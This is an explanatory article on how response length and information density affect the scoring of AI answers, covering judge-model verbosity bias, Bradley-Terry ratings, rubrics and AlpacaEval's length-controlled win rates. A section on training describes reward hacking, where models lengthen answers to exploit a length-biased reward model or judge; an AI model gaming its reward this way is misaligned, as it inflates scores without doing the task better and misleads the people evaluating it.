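# Response Length and Information Density as Measures of AI Model Quality

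## Length, verbosity and information density in the scoring of AI answers

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece, or token, at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Models differ a good deal in how much they write. Given the same simple question, one will reply in a word and another in three paragraphs with headings. Response length is the number of characters, words or tokens in the answer the user sees. It excludes the reasoning text, often hidden, that many models write before they answer.

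Longer answers take more time to read and usually cost more, because companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token. Length also makes a model's quality harder to measure. Researchers rank models by asking people, or other models, which of two answers is better, and both kinds of judge tend to favour the longer one, though not always for good reason. A high score may therefore come from a better model or just a wordier one, and telling which requires a careful definition of "wordy".

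### Units of length

A token is a chunk of text, often a whole word and sometimes part of one, that has its own number in a model's vocabulary. Anthropic's tutorial *Tokens* splits the sentence "The tokenizer rocks." in several ways. Using one token per character gives 20 tokens, and using one per word, plus one for the period, gives 4. Most tokenizers aim for a compromise between the two, which gives 5 tokens here because "tokenizer" is split into "token" and "izer".

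Different models have different tokenizers, so comparing their token counts partly compares their tokenizers. According to *Claude Opus 4.7*, Anthropic's announcement of a model released in April 2026, that model's new tokenizer turns the same text into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as its predecessor's did. At the top of that range, a 1,000-token answer becomes a 1,350-token answer, and its measured information per token drops by about a quarter. Tokens are the right unit for cost, but characters or words are safer for comparing how much different models write.

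### Three answers to one question

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger et al., 2026) presents YapBench, a test of how much longer models' answers are than a minimal sufficient answer. The paper illustrates the test with the question "What is the largest planet in our solar system?"

- "Jupiter."
- "Jupiter is the largest planet in the solar system. It is a gas giant about 143,000 kilometres wide, roughly eleven times as wide as Earth, and it has more than twice the mass of all the other planets combined."
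- "The largest planet in the solar system is Jupiter. No other planet in the solar system is larger than Jupiter. So, of all the planets in the solar system, the one that is the largest is the planet Jupiter."

| Reply | Words | Words beyond the one needed | Separate claims | Claims per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Unrequested facts | 39 | 38 | 5 | 0.13 |
| Repetition | 39 | 38 | 1 | 0.03 |

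The two paragraphs have the same length and the same verbosity, which is length beyond what the request needs. The user wanted one name, and each paragraph adds 38 words to it. The paragraphs differ only in information density, the amount of information divided by length. By this count, the factual paragraph is five times as dense as the repetitive one, or four times as dense if the two claims about Jupiter's width count as one.

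If the request were instead "Tell me about Jupiter", the factual paragraph would have the same length and density but be much less verbose, and the one-word reply would be useless. Verbosity depends on the request as well as the text, so nobody can judge it from the text alone.

Verbosity is awkward to rate. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) includes a prompt for rating it from 0 to 4, which defines it as "how much text the response uses relative to what was needed". This definition depends on the request, but the description of level 1 sets a fixed limit of "a few sentences at most". An earlier draft of the prompt confused verbosity with helpfulness, and one in ten of the ratings it produced was right.

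Density has a similar problem, because someone has to decide what counts as information. If only requested information counts, both 39-word paragraphs contain one useful claim and their densities are equal. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) defines density in roughly this way, as the share of an answer's wording that also occurs in a reference answer, multiplied by a penalty for running longer than the reference. With "Jupiter" as the reference, extra facts would lower the score about as much as repetition would.

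### Scoring answers that have no key

Unlike multiple-choice tests, most chatbot requests have no answer key, because there are many good ways to write a letter of complaint or explain inflation. An evaluator could write a reference answer and measure overlap with it, but *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) notes that it is difficult to collect references that cover all valid answers. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) adds that a definitive right answer may be unattainable for many complex tasks. Evaluators therefore rely on comparisons by humans or a judge model, or on grading against a list of criteria.

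Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is the best-known example of human comparison. A visitor types any request, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor votes for one of them, declares a tie, or marks both as bad, and only then sees the models' names. Chiang and colleagues asked visitors to compare answers rather than grade them because it is hard to get many strangers to apply the same grading standard.

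Later evidence supports that choice. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that did not change. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, but the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. Voters therefore became harder to satisfy without changing their relative preferences. However, comparing answers does not remove a constant bias, so if voters consistently prefer long answers, that preference still affects every vote.

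Votes are also slow and expensive to collect. The cheaper substitute is a judge model, a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) calls this the default approach for evaluating text at scale. In AlpacaEval, the benchmark that Dubois and colleagues set out to correct, the model under test and a fixed baseline model answer the same 805 instructions. A judge model, GPT-4 Turbo in that version, reads each pair of answers in random order and returns a probability that the tested model's answer is better.

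The average of those probabilities is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins against the baseline. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three instructions give a win rate of 60 percent. A model compared with itself scores 50 percent, and swapping the tested model and the baseline changes a 60 percent win rate to 40 percent. A judge that picked the repetitive paragraph about Jupiter over the single word would show verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers when the extra text adds nothing of value. This bias would raise a wordier model's win rate, just as better answers would.

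### The Bradley-Terry model

A win rate needs a common opponent. On Arena the pairings vary, and a model that mostly meets weak opponents will win more often than one that meets strong ones. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, deals with this by giving every competitor a single strength. If model A has strength *a* and model B has strength *b*, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

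The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in strengths. This function is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal strengths give a probability of 50 percent. A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

Leaderboards usually convert these strengths to a more readable scale, like that of chess ratings. By convention, a gap of 400 points means a tenfold difference in the odds of winning, as Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) explain in *What Wins a Vote?*, a study of the French government's arena Compar:IA.

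On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) rated Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,527 and the eighth-placed model, Claude Fable 5.2, at 1,502. On the 400-point convention, this 25-point gap corresponds to a difference in strength of 25 × ln(10) / 400, or about 0.144, which gives the leader a win probability of about 54 percent. The eighth-placed model should therefore win about 46 of every 100 decisive votes against the leader. The leader's expected share against Granite 4.1 8B, a small model rated at 1,305, is 78 percent.

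The gaps at the top are so small that a modest preference for long answers could change the order. "Strength" in the formula means whatever wins votes, and the basic version has no separate term for length, although one is easy to add. Arena's *FAQ* gives this flexibility as one reason for choosing the formula, and Arena uses it to adjust for style.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth points, that a judge uses to grade a single answer. Good criteria are narrow. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that requires an answer both to name George Washington as the first US president and to mention that he served two terms. Its guidelines reject this criterion and split it in two, so that an answer can earn credit for one fact without the other.

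In the simplest case, an answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, and the weights add up to 1. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong when all criteria have equal weight. Suppose the question is the capital of France, and the three criteria are naming Paris, including a heading and closing in a friendly way. A bare "Paris" scores one third, while a wrong city with a heading and a friendly closing scores two thirds. Someone would have to choose unequal weights, such as 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, to put the right answer ahead, 0.6 to 0.4.

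Rubrics can also reward length indirectly, because an answer that covers more is likely to meet more narrow criteria, and a rubric made only of positive criteria deducts nothing for the rest of the text. Rao and Callison-Burch's software allows criteria with negative weights, which could penalise padding if the judge notices it. On their set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash identified 70 percent of the answers that the reference labels classed as too brief, but only 14 percent of those classed as too verbose. The gap is large, although the result comes from one judge on a small test.

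### How a scoring bias becomes a writing habit

Developers also train models on preferences. They collect pairs of answers, ask people which is better, and use the choices to train a reward model, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes as a network that maps a request and an answer to a single score. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the difference between two rewards represents the log odds that a person will prefer one answer to the other. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, applied to answers instead of models. The chatbot then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If people chose the longer answer slightly too often, the reward model can learn to score longer answers higher, and the chatbot can then raise its reward by writing more. According to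 *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer answers are over-represented among the preferred ones in such datasets, and training amplifies the skew. Raising the score without doing the job better is called reward hacking, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says its most common form is exploiting style, above all length. In an experiment in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), the average answer of the open model Qwen3-8B doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens under a standard training method.

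### What the extra text contains

Some requests need long answers. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that length may reflect completeness, so correcting a ranking for length can remove real quality along with bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a case from Bu and colleagues (2025) in which two methods of weakening the link between length and reward also reduced reward models' overall agreement with human preferences. The failure rate more than doubled on requests where people favoured the longer answer.

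Extra text can also introduce mistakes. Borisov and colleagues cite an experiment by Chiang and Lee (2024) that used arithmetic word problems with the answers already stated in them. Models trained on human preferences still wrote long calculations and often made mistakes in them. A character count includes needed content, padding and errors alike.

Dividing information by length seems like the natural remedy if the information can be counted, but it can easily fail. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) divides the number of extracted keywords by the number of words. The keyword count hit its ceiling on all but the shortest answers, so the density score was almost perfectly inverse to length, and the paper does not treat it as independent evidence. Can any density measure reliably capture something that a word count does not?

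It is also unclear whether brevity indicates ability. A capable model may be better at omitting unnecessary material, but developers can also train a weak model to be terse, and a user can make it terse with one line of instructions. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, that average output on benchmark questions was growing about 2.2-fold a year for models without a reasoning stage and about fivefold a year for reasoning models. Models were also becoming more capable over that period, so the trend offers little support for a simple link between brevity and ability. A fair test would have to compare models while holding their tuning and instructions as constant as possible.

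## How judge models respond to longer answers

Measuring verbosity bias requires pairs of answers in which the extra text adds nothing of value. Such pairs are hard to find because longer answers usually contain more information, so a judge that picks them may be right. Researchers have tried several ways around this problem, and their results range from a large bias to almost none, sometimes for the same judge model.

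### The first tests

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether judge models prefer answers padded with repetition. It took 23 answers containing numbered lists from MT-Bench, the paper's own set of 80 conversational questions. It had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded list in front of the original, so an answer with five items now had ten and made every point twice. A judge failed if it rated the padded answer above the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers, and GPT-4 failed on 2. The judges always declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so the padding caused the failures.

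GPT-4, which had looked nearly immune to length bias, did less well with ordinary answers in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023). Saito and colleagues had one small model write 100 answers to each of three creative requests, such as a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and asked GPT-4 to compare pairs of them. GPT-4 leaned towards the longer answer and almost always chose it when the difference in length was large. They did not count this as proof of bias, since a longer blog post may be better, so they also used conversations in which a person had already marked the more helpful of two versions. GPT-4 usually agreed with the person when the person had chosen the longer version, and much less often when the person had chosen the shorter. The gap between the two agreement rates was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5.

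The two findings about GPT-4 are compatible because a repeated list is easy to spot, while a long answer padded with new but unhelpful sentences is harder to mark down.

### What each kind of test can detect

Most later work uses one of three designs.

- **Add filler.** The researcher lengthens an answer without adding content and asks the judge to compare the two versions. An unbiased judge should call a tie or choose the original. The difficulty is in the filler. If it is crude, the test only measures whether the judge can spot repetition, and if it is good, it may make the answer clearer and deserve to win.
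- **Cut text.** The researcher removes part of a complete answer, and the judge should prefer the complete version. A judge that simply likes length will pass too, so this test cannot reveal verbosity bias. It can reveal a judge that likes short answers whatever they leave out.
- **Split by length.** The researcher takes pairs with human labels and compares the judge's accuracy when the better answer is the longer one with its accuracy when the better answer is the shorter one. Saito and colleagues worked this way. The text is natural, but the method treats the human choice as correct, so it misses any bias that people and judges share. The pairs in which the shorter answer wins may also be harder for another reason, for example because the longer answer contains an error that the judge cannot detect.

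*AudioJudge* (2025) tested models that judge spoken answers on pairs that people had rated as ties, and every judge preferred the longer recording. The ranking of the competing systems still held, because tied pairs made up only about a fifth of the data and the preference for length did not favour any particular system.

### Padding and truncation in five judges

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tests judge models on both padded and truncated answers. For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 pairs, each with a base answer (64 words on average) and an expansion (178 words) meant to elaborate without adding facts. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the longer answer minus the share in which it picks the shorter one, with ties counting for neither. A judge that always picked the longer answer would score +1. For the truncation test, Soumik cut 25 thorough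 answers, averaging 485 words, to about 40 percent of their length, ending each at a sentence boundary.

In the filler test with a minimal prompt, Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemini models favoured the longer version, with scores from +0.24 to +0.44. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter version at −0.12. All five models nearly always chose a complete answer over a truncated one. Claude did so in all 25 cases, so its result in the filler test does not reflect a general preference for shorter answers.

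Soumik concludes that verbosity bias varies by model family, which may be true, but the evidence is thin. Claude's score of −0.12 on 50 pairs is a net difference of six pairs towards shorter answers, which could easily be chance unless Claude rated nearly all the other pairs as ties. When Soumik prompted the judges to reason step by step and score five criteria, including completeness and depth of reasoning, Claude moved to +0.14 and GPT-4o to +0.28, and all five judges favoured the longer answer. The same prompt raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench from 58.0 to 69.5 percent, so a judge can agree more with humans while also favouring longer answers more.

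In 16 of the 50 pairs, the answer meant to be an expansion was shorter than the base answer. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so in about a third of the test the "longer" answer is the one without the filler. An earlier version of the analysis scored by the answer's position instead. One of the paper's headline claims, that every judge disliked the longer version, contradicts the corrected figures and seems to be left over from that earlier version.

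Formatting had a larger effect than length for most of these judges. Four of the five preferred text with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose, with scores of 0.40 to 0.76 on the same scale. Long answers often have more formatting, so in a test on natural answers, an effect of formatting can look like an effect of length.

### Near-zero scores for the same models

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran a much larger audit, with 21 judges and 2,391 pairs of unaltered MT-Bench answers. For each judge, they computed the Pearson correlation between its verdicts and the length of answer A minus the length of answer B. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect positive straight-line relationship, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge and below 0.005 for all but three. They suggest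 that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially over the past two generations of models, and recommend that people who validate judges stop emphasizing verbosity bias under standard pairwise prompts.

All five of Soumik's judges were among the 21.

| Judge | Filler test, minimal prompt | Filler test, reasoning and criteria | Complete answer chosen over truncated | Correlation on unaltered pairs |
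|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 22 of 25 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 25 of 25 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 25 of 25 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 24 of 25 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 25 of 25 | 0.0035 |

*The first three columns of results come from Soumik and the last from Norman and colleagues.*

The models are the same, so progress between model generations cannot explain the difference. Even their ranking changes, with Claude having the lowest score in the filler test with a minimal prompt but the highest correlation of the five.

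Different definitions explain part of the difference between the two results. Soumik's score comes from pairs of answers built to be equal in content, so little except length and style can decide the verdict. Norman and colleagues' correlation comes from answers by different models. In many of those pairs one answer is plainly better, so length can affect the verdict only when the answers are close in quality.

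People rated 24 percent of the MT-Bench pairs in Soumik's sample as ties. Suppose Llama's +0.44 lean applies only to those pairs, and that in the rest Llama picks the better answer, which is the shorter one half the time. As a rough estimate, its overall lean would be 0.24 × 0.44, or about 0.11, and the correlation would be about the same or a little lower. The reported correlation is about a hundredth of that size.

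Something else must therefore be lowering the figures. Pearson's correlation only detects linear relationships, so if judges reward length up to a point and penalize rambling, the two effects can cancel out. The close pairs in MT-Bench may also differ much less in length than Soumik's pairs do. Another cause could be how Norman and colleagues calculated the length difference. They showed each pair in both orders, but their definition leaves unclear whether the difference changes sign when the answers swap places. If it did not, the two orders would cancel and give a correlation near zero for any judge.

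The near-zero values look odd for two other reasons. First, with 2,391 pairs, a judge that ignored length would typically show a chance correlation of 0.01 to 0.02, positive or negative, and nearly all the reported values are smaller than that. The judges share the same pairs, so the 21 results are not independent, but this is still surprising. Second, *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which presents a tool for analysing evaluation data, had earlier reported that answer length correlated strongly with win rate on MT-Bench, both for GPT-4 and for human annotators. Norman and colleagues' judges matched the human choice on 79 to 85 percent of the pairs that people did not call ties. If people's choices correlate with length and judges mostly agree with people, the judges' verdicts should correlate with length too. Win rates average over many pairs, so they can correlate with length more strongly than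 single verdicts do, but it is hard to see why the correlation for single pairs would vanish.

In the large audit, knowing which answer was longer barely helped predict the verdict, at least on that set and with that prompt. The audit did not pad any answers, so it does not show that these judges would resist padding. Norman and colleagues warn against reading the result as proof that the bias is gone. They used a single prompt and switched off or limited the reasoning stage of models that have one.

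Soumik's figures show that elaboration can sway some judges when content is about equal. The figures come from only 50 pairs, with filler from one model, so they cannot show how often this changes a real comparison. The filler test is probably the more relevant of the two for a developer who trains a model against a judge, because training can make padding common even if it was rare before.

### Desirability and information mass

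So far, length has stood in for whatever the judge is responding to. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the ingredients. They assume that a judge's view of the quality of an answer *z* to a request *x* has two parts:

Q(z | x) ∝ D(z | x) + H(z | x)

D is desirability, the probability that the judge will accept the answer. It reflects qualities such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, and by definition does not depend on length. H is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length. A model wins a comparison when its answer has the higher Q.

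Hu and colleagues measure information mass as conditional entropy, using a formula that John von Neumann devised for quantum mechanics. Earlier work had applied the formula to the vectors, or lists of numbers, that a language model uses to represent a text. The entropy is high when the vectors point in many different directions and low when they bunch together. Repeating a text adds vectors but no new directions, so in principle it leaves the entropy unchanged. The entropy doesn't measure whether the information is true or wanted, which counts toward desirability instead.

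Hu and colleagues had a November 2023 version of GPT-4 answer the AlpacaEval instructions under various prompts, then judge those answers against its own ordinary answers, which score 50 percent by construction. To vary desirability, they asked for answers that were biased, contradictory, illogical, toxic or full of unrelated detail, while keeping entropy as even as they could. These answers won far less than half the time, while answers written to be logical or relevant won more than half the time. Repeating the ordinary answer three times tripled its length but also pushed the win rate below 50 percent.

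In one experiment, researchers varied information mass by asking for concise or detailed answers. The concise answers won 16 percent of comparisons and the detailed answers won 66 percent. Answers to a prompt requesting detail, relevance and logic together won 70 percent.

Tripled text lost in these experiments, so this judge did not reward length alone. The experiments do not show that it rewarded information rather than length, because the concise and detailed prompts changed both at once, and entropy rises with word count in Hu and colleagues' data. Separating the two would require a well-written answer that uses more words to convey the same content. Soumik's expansion pairs come closest to this, and three of the five judges there preferred the longer version.

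### Matching the length of the reference answer

AlpacaEval compares every model's answers with the same reference answers, however long the model's answers are. Hu and colleagues' alternative, AdapAlpaca, uses five sets of references, all written by GPT-4, with lengths of 0–200, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000 words. A 250-word answer is compared with a reference from the 200–400 set. Dubois and colleagues' length-controlled win rate keeps the same references for all answers, then adjusts for length statistically.

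Hu and colleagues also had people judge the same comparisons.

| GPT-4 prompt | AlpacaEval, judge | AlpacaEval, people | AdapAlpaca, judge | AdapAlpaca, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0% | 10.8% | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 61.6% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 70.2% | 66.7% | 57.8% | 58.9% |

The judge's win rates differ from those of human raters by 3 to 5 points with the ordinary references, but by only about 1 point with matched references. Matching also moves both sets of win rates towards 50 percent, so the human raters had also been responding to length or to something correlated with it.

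Concise answers still win fewer than 30 percent of the matched comparisons. They may really be worse, but the bands are also wide enough that a 50-word answer and a 190-word reference fall in the same one. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that writing an answer to a set length may change its quality. They also used the same model to judge the answers and to write the references.

Length-matched references help show how much of an improvement comes from length. Hu and colleagues tested three sizes of TÜLU 2, an open model, before and after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The training lengthened the average answer by 39 to 45 percent. The largest version's win rate rose by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and by 7.0 on AdapAlpaca, which uses the matched references. The smallest version's rose by 4.7 and 3.2. On these figures, matching for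 length removes between a sixth and a third of the improvement.

### Whether a preference for information is a bias

People in Hu and colleagues' study preferred the detailed answers and penalised the concise ones more than the judge, GPT-4, did. If human choice is the standard, GPT-4 did not penalise brevity enough. Saito and colleagues take a similar view of judges that replace human annotators in training, which they assess by agreement with people, even if people like long answers.

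Rewarding a fuller answer seems right for open questions, since someone who asks for an explanation of inflation usually wants more than one sentence. It seems less justified when the request is narrow. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the user gives a tweet and asks whether it is offensive. GPT-4 chose an answer of more than 500 words, while people chose a shorter one. The longer answer contained more information, but little of the extra was useful to the user.

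Some of the preference for longer answers also comes from the instructions. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) points out that common judging prompts tell the model to consider depth and level of detail. A judge that favours detailed answers under such a prompt is following its instructions, so it is odd to call this a defect of the model.

The stronger reason to call it a bias is that judges can prefer false information. Zou and colleagues tested this with vision-language models, which take images and text as input. In one example, the judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park in a photograph. The correct answer was that the name was not visible. The other answer gave an invented name and included the false claim that it was carved on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model answered that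 the name could not be determined when asked the question directly.

To measure the effect, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, without seeing the image or considering accuracy. They then compared each judge's accuracy on pairs where the better answer was more informative with its accuracy on pairs where the better answer was less informative. On the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, GPT-4o as judge agreed with people 85.3 percent of the time in the first group and 26.3 percent in the second, a gap of 59 points. Splitting the same pairs by length gave a gap of 32.9 points.

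The second kind of pair made up only 32 percent of the benchmark, so GPT-4o's overall accuracy was 66 percent. With equal numbers of both kinds, it would be about 56 percent, not much better than chance. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only one point.

Controlling for length reduced the bias but did not remove it. When Zou and colleagues kept only pairs of nearly equal length, GPT-4o's gap fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7. A length-matched benchmark such as AdapAlpaca would probably leave much of this bias in place, at least for questions about images.

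Making the judge check the facts first helped. In Zou and colleagues' method, the judge corrects both answers against the image, merges the corrected versions, and compares the original answers with the result. GPT-4o's accuracy on the difficult pairs rose from 26.3 to 45.3 percent, and it rose on the easier pairs too. The gap by length shrank from 32.9 to 20.3 points, although the method doesn't directly address length. Some of the apparent preference for longer answers therefore seems to come from a failure to check details.

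### Translation scores that fall with length

In translation, the bias can instead be against longer texts. Quality estimation metrics score a translation without comparing it to a reference, and many follow a scheme that deducts points for each error. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested four of these metrics: two specially trained models, MetricX-24 and CometKiwi, and two Gemini models prompted to find and grade errors.

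Zhang and colleagues' main test used professional translations from English into ten languages, which they treated as free of errors. They scored the first one or two sentences of each document, then repeatedly added the next short segment and scored the longer passage, up to five segments. Adding correct text introduces no errors, so the score should have stayed the same. On a 100-point scale, it fell by between 1.5 and 8.5 points, depending on the metric and the language. A minor error lowers the score by 4 points on this scale, so the largest drop is equivalent to about two minor errors. They argue that small flaws the translators missed could not produce drops of that size, even though a longer text has more room for them.

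One of the four was Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose scores fell by 1.8 to 8.5 points. In Soumik's filler test, the same model strongly favored longer answers. A chatbot answer can gain credit by covering more, but the source text fixes what a translation has to contain, so under an error-counting scheme each extra sentence can only lose points. Judges may treat summaries similarly. Saito and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which GPT-4 gave shorter summaries higher marks when it graded them one at a time.

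Zhang and colleagues also compared shorter and longer translations of the same passage when two bilingual raters had judged them equal in quality. The effect here was weaker. An unbiased metric would score the shorter version higher 50 percent of the time. MetricX-24 did so 56.0 percent of the time for translations out of English and 51.7 percent for translations into English. CometKiwi did so 50.4 and 60.4 percent of the time, respectively.

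They trace the problem in MetricX-24 to its training data. Long passages without errors are rare there, so the model learned to predict errors in long text. Larger versions of the model were no better. Training it to predict errors per unit of length, then multiplying by the length, reduced the drop for passages of more than three segments.

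## Length-controlled win rates

AdapAlpaca, the length-matched benchmark of Hu and colleagues, needs new reference answers and new judgments. A few months earlier, Dubois and colleagues had avoided both by keeping AlpacaEval's existing answers and judgments and using a regression to estimate what the win rate would have been at equal length. Later benchmarks used the same idea. The scores in the Dubois paper date from March 2024, so they are now evidence about the method but only weak evidence about current models.

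### Why AlpacaEval needed a correction

AlpacaEval began as a development tool for Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford University. Its designers did not correct for length because the people in their data also liked long answers. An early version of Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard*, which compared models with OpenAI's older Davinci003 model, carried a warning that GPT-4 and Claude might favour longer outputs. Developers then began to compete on the leaderboard. According to Dubois and colleagues, this competition showed that models could exploit the judge's biases in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

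By 2024, GPT-4 Turbo was both the baseline and the judge. Its answers averaged 2,049 characters, compared with 1,388 for Claude 3 Opus and 1,140 for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. A judge biased toward longer answers would therefore have underrated some of the strongest competitors.

Dubois and colleagues asked what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's. This can't be observed directly, but a regression can estimate it from existing answers. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a paper on training models with AI-generated preferences, had already done a simple version of this. It fitted a logistic regression whose only input was the ratio of the two answers' lengths, and took the predicted win rate at a ratio of 1.

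### The three terms of the regression

AlpacaEval's regression has three terms. The baseline never changes, so its own parameters can go into those of the tested model, which leaves this formula for a single instruction:

P(tested model wins) = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(d / s) + ψ · γ)

The first term, θ, is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline, measured in log odds. It is negative for a weaker model.

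The second term is the effect of length. *d* is the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and *s* is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. It gives length diminishing returns, so another 500 characters matter less when an answer is already 3,000 characters longer than the baseline's.

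The third term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction (γ) and how much the tested model's chances depend on it (ψ). For example, the baseline may be much better at coding than at other tasks, so every model would tend to lose on coding requests. The term explains some of the variation in the verdicts, which makes the estimates of the other two terms more precise, but it does not correct for length.

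Dubois and colleagues first fit γ for each instruction, using all the models together. They then fit θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, so adding a new model to the leaderboard does not change the other models' scores.

To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average over the instructions:

Length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic(θ + ψ · γ)

If two models are evenly matched on an instruction, θ and ψ · γ add up to zero. With φ set to 1, an answer from the tested model that is one standard deviation longer has a length term of tanh(1), or 0.76, and a predicted chance of winning of logistic(0.76), or about 68 percent. If the answer is shorter by the same amount, the chance is 32 percent. At two standard deviations longer, the chance rises only to 72 percent, and it levels off at about 73 percent as length increases further. Without the length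 term, the chance is 50 percent in every case.

Real corrections were about this size. Controlling for length raised the June 2023 GPT-4's win rate from 15.8 percent to 30.2 percent, a shift of roughly 0.84 in log odds.

The controlled rate can still be read as an ordinary win rate against the baseline. The fitted numbers also give a predicted win rate for any two models on the leaderboard, even if no judge has compared them. For example, Claude 3 Opus had a controlled rate of 40.4 percent against the baseline, and its predicted win rate against the June 2023 GPT-4 is about 61 percent if the instruction term is ignored.

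### Concise and verbose versions of the same model

A model's score should not change much when it is told to write more. Dubois and colleagues tested this by asking six models either to be as concise as possible while keeping all necessary information, or to answer in as much detail as possible.

| Model | Raw, standard | Raw, concise to verbose | Controlled, standard | Controlled, concise to verbose |
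|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 50.0 | 22.9 to 64.3 | 50.0 | 41.9 to 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 18.3 | 13.7 to 24.6 | 23.7 | 23.0 to 23.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 15.8 | 9.4 to 23.2 | 30.2 | 21.6 to 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.7 | 9.2 to 24.4 | 25.3 | 18.2 to 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2 | 7.4 to 12.8 | 19.3 | 15.8 to 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.6 | 2.0 to 2.9 | 5.9 | 4.5 to 6.8 |

*Win rates in percent, from Dubois and colleagues.*

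GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 percent depending on one line of instructions, while its length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent. Dubois and colleagues' overall measure is the standard deviation across the three prompts, normalised for the size of the scores. Length control reduced it from about 25 percent to 10 percent.

The correction worked less well for the other models, apart from Mixtral. The gap between the concise and verbose versions of the June 2023 GPT-4 shrank only from 13.8 points to 12.2, and GPT-3.5's grew from 5.4 to 6.2. Points understate the correction's effect because it also raises these models' win rates, and a given change in the odds moves a win rate less when it is near zero. In log odds, the gap shrank by about 40 percent for the June 2023 GPT-4 and by a third for GPT-3.5, compared with nearly 80 percent for GPT-4 Turbo. Alpaca's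 did not shrink at all. Even after the correction, asking Claude 2.1 for detail brought it level with the June 2023 GPT-4 under the standard prompt.

### Agreement with human rankings

Dubois and colleagues also compared AlpacaEval's ranking with Chatbot Arena's, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order. Across 38 models, length control raised the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. The bootstrap p-value for the improvement was 0.07, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

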